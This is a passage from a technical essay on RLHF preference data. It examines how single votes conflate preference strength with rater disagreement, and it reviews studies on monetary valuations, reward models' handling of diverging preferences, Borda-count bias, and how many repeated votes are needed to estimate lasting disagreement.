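The strongest and weakest groups differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The difference was 4.2 points in the training data, which supplied 57,566 hidden votes.

The audit's perfect scores, in which none of the 3,929 hidden raters disagreed, may partly reflect how the dataset was filtered. Its creators had already removed much of the disagreement, leaving three judgments per pair. A rule that dropped pairs with judgments more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3 would produce exactly this pattern, because a dissenter at −1 or below could remain only if both other raters had given a 1.

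Even without that problem, Khorasani and colleagues state that the audit can't distinguish a larger utility gap from a larger gap relative to noise, because they observed neither the true gap nor the true noise. A grade of 3 could mean that the choice matters a lot or that the grader is sure. They developed one training method for strength measured in utility and another for strength in units of noise. With the smaller of their two language models, each method did slightly better on one of two test sets.

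Repeated votes leave the same ambiguity. Raters in the memory-use study repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones, and either meaning could explain the difference, if it wasn't just chance. Response times, another proxy that Kaufmann and colleagues consider in *ResponseRank*, are no clearer, since a rater may answer slowly only because the text is long.

### Paying and trading

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the improved answer nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters to express their preferences as amounts of money.

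No training method that uses only which response a person prefers can always find the model that person likes most. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. One person cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. Both people give the same answers when they compare responses to each prompt, but they prefer different models. A method that uses only those answers must choose the same model for both people, so one of them gets the model they like less.

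To avoid this, Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers said this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing. In one experiment, labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the labeler's preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on choices alone did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, using the amounts gave the right model 92 percent of the time and using the choices 33 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because either answer counted as right when the labeler liked both models equally.

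This is good evidence that amounts contain information about intensity that choices lack, at least within one person. Noise is also less of a problem for amounts than for votes. If the errors in a patient's daily valuations average out to zero, the average of many valuations will approach $10,000 however much they vary. One amount from each rater is enough to estimate the average gap in dollars across a population. But the spread of those amounts reflects both lasting disagreement and noise, so measuring agreement would still require repeated valuations from each rater.

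Measuring strength of preference in money requires assumptions. The labelers only stated what they would pay, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research that found stated and real payments to be broadly similar. They also assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. Baccelli and Mongin favor a method without money that the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. For example, a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If both swaps would benefit her, her choice shows which improvement she values more.

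A collector could do the same with AI responses by giving a rater the worse answers to two prompts and offering to upgrade one. The patient could choose between getting the better treatment and getting two dollars instead of one, and would surely choose the treatment. That choice would show that the better treatment matters more than the extra dollar, even though the patient chooses much less consistently between treatments than between one dollar and two. But each trade only shows which of two differences matters more to one person, and that person may choose inconsistently between trades too.

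Stated amounts still need a common scale before a developer can add them up across people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This changes how much each rater counts in the total, but not which model any one rater prefers, since all of that rater's utilities are multiplied by the same number. Suppose one rater would pay $2 for answer A and another would pay $6 for answer B, and their amounts over many questions have standard deviations of $1 and $6. B wins by $6 to $2 before the division, but A wins by 2 to 1 after it.

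Dividing is right if the second rater is richer or tends to use large numbers, but wrong if that rater cares more about what the answers contain. Whitfill and Slocum don't have to decide which is true, because they define their goal as satisfying the developer's own preferences, which doesn't require weighing people against each other. A developer who wants to weigh them could give everyone the same number of tokens to spend across all the questions. This would stop richer raters from outbidding poorer ones, but it would assume that everyone has the same total amount at stake.

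## What does the ambiguity do to a reward model, and how many repeats would remove it?

A reward model trained on single votes turns a 70 percent vote share into a score gap of 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater leans mildly toward the first item (population A), the raters form two firm camps (B), or they disagree with each other and also waver individually (C).

Developers who have several votes per pair often train on the majority's choice instead of on every vote. This makes the gap larger but no more informative, because it is the same for A and B. Across many pairs where the first item has a 70 percent vote share, the majority of three raters picks it 78 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 1.29. With five raters, the figures are 84 percent and 1.64.

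The next stage of training can magnify the gap further. In the usual formulation, which Shirali and colleagues set out, the tuned language model gives a response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behavior. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.85, the tuned model gives the higher-reward response 70 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99.98 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

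### Do reward models notice that people disagree?

Anonymous votes can't distinguish A from B, but they show which pairs were close. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models learn even that. They used MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, and the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

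For each dataset, they trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. An ordinary reward model should give a diverging pair a smaller score gap. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair looks more divided to the model than a randomly chosen pair of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The version of the paper published in 2025 reports these results:

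| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy on votes | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy on votes | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

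The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Two existing reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, also did worse than guessing, scoring 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. A developer who checked only a model's accuracy at predicting votes would miss this, because the first and third models in the table have almost the same accuracy.

The ambiguity between A and B doesn't explain this failure, because a model that had learned every vote share would give smaller gaps to pairs with closer votes and should beat 0.5. One likely reason is that the model also gives small gaps to pairs whose responses everyone finds about equally good. In the 2024 preprint, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority choices gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called ties, 0.79 on pairs with high agreement and 0.80 on diverging pairs. Diverging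 pairs may often differ in some obvious way, such as length, that makes the model confident even though people are split.

The model with means and variances does better because it learns from graded answers. It treats each response's reward as a normal distribution and assumes that an annotator reports a tie if draws from the two distributions differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. These fixed boundaries let the model distinguish a small average difference from a wide spread of opinion. But the spread combines differences between raters with each rater's own noise. Because each annotator judged a pair only once, even a perfect version of this model would give the same output for a group whose members firmly disagree and a group whose members all waver between strong preferences for one response and the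 other.

The label "diverging" has the same limitation. If four raters all have a choice probability of 0.7, at least one will disagree with the others on 75 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of diverging pairs, found likely causes in the text, and concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from mistakes. They listed differences in length as a cause for 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses for 14 and 24 percent. This is good evidence of what the raters disagreed about, but weaker evidence that each would take the same side again, since a rater can also waver over how much detail they want.

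Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. With a standard judging prompt, the judge named a winner on 73.8 percent of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of its high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3 and 64.6 percent, so there the judge was somewhat less decisive when people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at ambiguous requests, where a model can reasonably either ask what the user meant or answer several interpretations at once. The judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10 and those that asked for clarification 6.94, which penalizes developers who chose to have their models ask.

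### Aiming for the average reward

A developer who has to serve everyone with one model might try to maximize the average reward, which Shirali and colleagues argue is the natural goal. Votes determine each user's rewards only up to a constant, so the developer needs a way of combining them that doesn't depend on those constants. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off user does depend on them. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum meets the requirement, and equal weights treat everyone alike.

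Anonymous votes do not reveal which response has the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap.

Training still produces some ranking. With enough data, it ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random user prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on votes without a separate reward model, and say that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. They give an example with three equally common types of user who read summaries:

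| User type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, and nobody strongly prefers it. But two of the three types of rater prefer it to the long summary and two prefer it to the short one, so it gets 50.3 percent of the votes against each. Training therefore ranks it first. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly but puts the medium summary about 0.01 ahead, when it should be 0.33 behind. More votes would make the analyst more certain of this wrong order.

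The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the collector included. In another example, raising one response's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two ranks first, even though nobody's preferences change. To see how common this might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and others from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. Some change in the mix of alternatives would alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

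A collector who gets votes from every type of user can learn the average reward by using only the cases in which all types agree. If users follow Bradley–Terry and vote independently, the odds that they all pick one response rather than all picking the other are the product of their individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of their reward gaps. In the summary example, the odds for long over medium are e³ for the first type and e^−1 for each of the other two. Their product is e, so when all three types agree, they choose the long summary 73 percent of the time. The log odds are 1, and dividing by the number of types gives 0.33, the correct average gap.

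The method discards most of the votes, because these three types agree in only 9 percent of rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss function from a broad class of those that train the language model directly can reach the right answer only if it ignores every case of disagreement. In population B the two camps never agree, so the method would have no data.

They tried it on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using Anthropic's HH dataset relabeled by three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and mid-length conversations. In one version of the data, each pair had a single vote from a random type. In the other, the three types voted on each pair until they all agreed, so the researchers had repeated votes and also knew the types.

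| Training method | Agreement with true average reward, one random vote | Agreement, consensus of all types |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The reward model and DPO each gained 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, or 368 test cases. The better data removed about two fifths of the reward model's errors, so anonymous votes had substantially reduced its accuracy. Most of DPO's errors remained and must have had other causes.

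### When the ambiguity is harmless

If a developer only needs to know which response gets more votes, the answer is the same in A and B. The vote share is also enough to predict how often a random user will pick the first response. If all raters have the same preferences, the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their rewards, so a reward model trained on single votes gets the order right. Assuming shared preferences may be a fair approximation when one response contains an error that anyone can check.

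In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) pursued a goal of this harmless kind, although their method treats agreement as strength. They had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained a reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores the more those votes agreed. The extra margin was 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for a 7–3 split and 0 for an even split. They describe the margin as the strength of the group's preference, but populations A and B would both get 0.4. The ten votes also came from one model, so they resemble repeats by a single wavering rater more than a poll of ten people.

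Three annotators estimated how ten people would vote on 150 pairs, and the reward model's predictions were compared with these estimates. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be correct, the margin raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The margin helped to predict vote shares, which doesn't require separating strength of preference from agreement. Using the same margin to decide how much a response matters to people would be a mistake.

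The ambiguity does matter to a developer who is deciding whether to offer different answers to different users, because that decision requires estimating τ, the lasting disagreement.

### How many repeats does one pair need?

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives sample sizes for a simple rule. If α, the share with no preference, is above a threshold, the developer asks a better question. Otherwise, the developer personalizes if τ is above its own threshold and averages the votes if it is not. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any pair's true τ or α and the corresponding threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of making any mistake. With L = log(6Q/δ), it is enough to collect, for each pair,

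- 32L/Γ² raters who answer twice;
- 128L/Γ² single votes;
- 2L/Γ² votes with a "no preference" option.

For one pair, at a distance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the collector would need about 15,300 repeats, 61,300 single votes and 960 votes with the option. To be 95 percent sure of getting all of 1,000 pairs right, the collector would need about 37,000 repeats and 150,000 single votes per pair.

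A collector can manage with far fewer than these numbers, which guarantee success in any population. The numbers are also four times as large because the proof limits each estimate's error to half of Γ, although any error smaller than Γ would lead to the right action. In population C, where τ is 0.16, about 300 raters who each answer twice would be enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Their votes would also give the vote share, so the collector would not need separate single votes.

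The paper's simulation used even smaller samples. It had 360 artificial pairs, 120 for each of the three actions, and both thresholds were 0.15. In pairs that called for averaging, τ and α were both 0.02, while in the others one of the two was 0.35. Each pair got 512 single votes and between 2 and 64 votes of each richer kind. A rough calculation suggests that even with 64 repeats, the rule would mistake about 15 percent of the noisy pairs for divided ones.

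Even 300 repeats per pair would be too expensive for most datasets. A collection of 10,000 pairs would need six million votes.

### Three votes per pair

Estimating the average τ over many pairs is much cheaper. The collector takes a random sample of pairs and has two raters vote once on each. One of the two votes again later, without seeing their first answer and with the positions of the two responses re-randomized. For each pair, the analyst records whether the two raters' first votes differ and whether the repeated vote differs from that rater's first. The rate of the first kind of disagreement across the sample, minus the rate of the second, estimates half the average τ, by the identity derived earlier.

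Suppose the collector does this for 1,000 pairs that all resemble population C. Two raters disagree 42 percent of the time and a rater changes their answer 34 percent of the time, so the expected gap is 0.08. On any one pair, the difference is 1 if only the two raters disagree, −1 if only the repeat differs, and 0 otherwise. These cases have probabilities of 25, 17 and 58 percent, which gives a variance of 0.414. The standard error of the average is

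√(0.414/1,000) ≈ 0.020.

The estimate of τ is twice the gap of 0.08, or 0.16, with a standard error of 0.04. The gap would be 0 in population A and 0.42 in population B, so 3,000 votes are enough to rule out both. About a fifth of the disagreement between raters would be lasting, since 0.08/0.42 is 0.19.

The analyst can lower the standard error slightly, to 0.018, without more votes by comparing the second rater's vote with each of the first rater's two answers and averaging the results.

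Differences between pairs don't distort the estimate, because a pair with an obvious winner makes raters agree more both with each other and with themselves, and the subtraction removes the effect. The standard error, however, assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same 20 people provided all the repeats, their habits would affect many pairs at once, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the standard error indicates.

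Memory is a more serious problem because collecting more pairs would not reduce it. If raters repeated their first answer from memory 10 percent of the time, the rate of changed answers in population C would fall from 34 to 30.6 percent and the gap would rise from 0.08 to 0.114. That error is larger than the standard error with 1,000 pairs, so a collector who already has 1,000 pairs should spend money on longer delays between the two votes before adding more pairs.

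The same sample can be used to estimate the average α. If a third rater judges each pair with a "no preference" option and uses it 30 percent of the time, the standard error for 1,000 votes is about 1.4 percentage points.

But we can infer little about any single pair from an average. A τ of 0.16 could mean that every pair resembles population C, or that 19 percent of pairs resemble B, with firm camps, and 81 percent resemble A, with no lasting disagreement. Each pattern of three votes is equally common in both cases, so no number of pairs would distinguish them. The developer would want to personalize a fifth of the responses in the second case, but the first has no such clear group of pairs.

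The developer also could not identify the divided pairs from three votes per pair. A rater changing their answer would rule out firm camps on that pair. The best sign of firm camps is when one rater gives the same answer twice and the other disagrees. This happens on 42 percent of pairs like B but also on 21 percent of pairs like A. Since pairs like A are four times as common, a pair with this pattern has only a 32 percent chance of being like B.

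With four raters per pair, two of whom answer twice, an analyst could estimate how much τ varies from pair to pair. Another option is to sort the pairs into groups before collecting any votes. In one group of 1,000 pairs, the two responses might differ mainly in length, and in another group, one response in each pair might contain a factual error. If the annotators in *Diverging Preferences* were divided by taste, τ should be clearly above zero in the first group. The developer could then decide whether to offer a choice of length in general, without knowing which pairs divide people.
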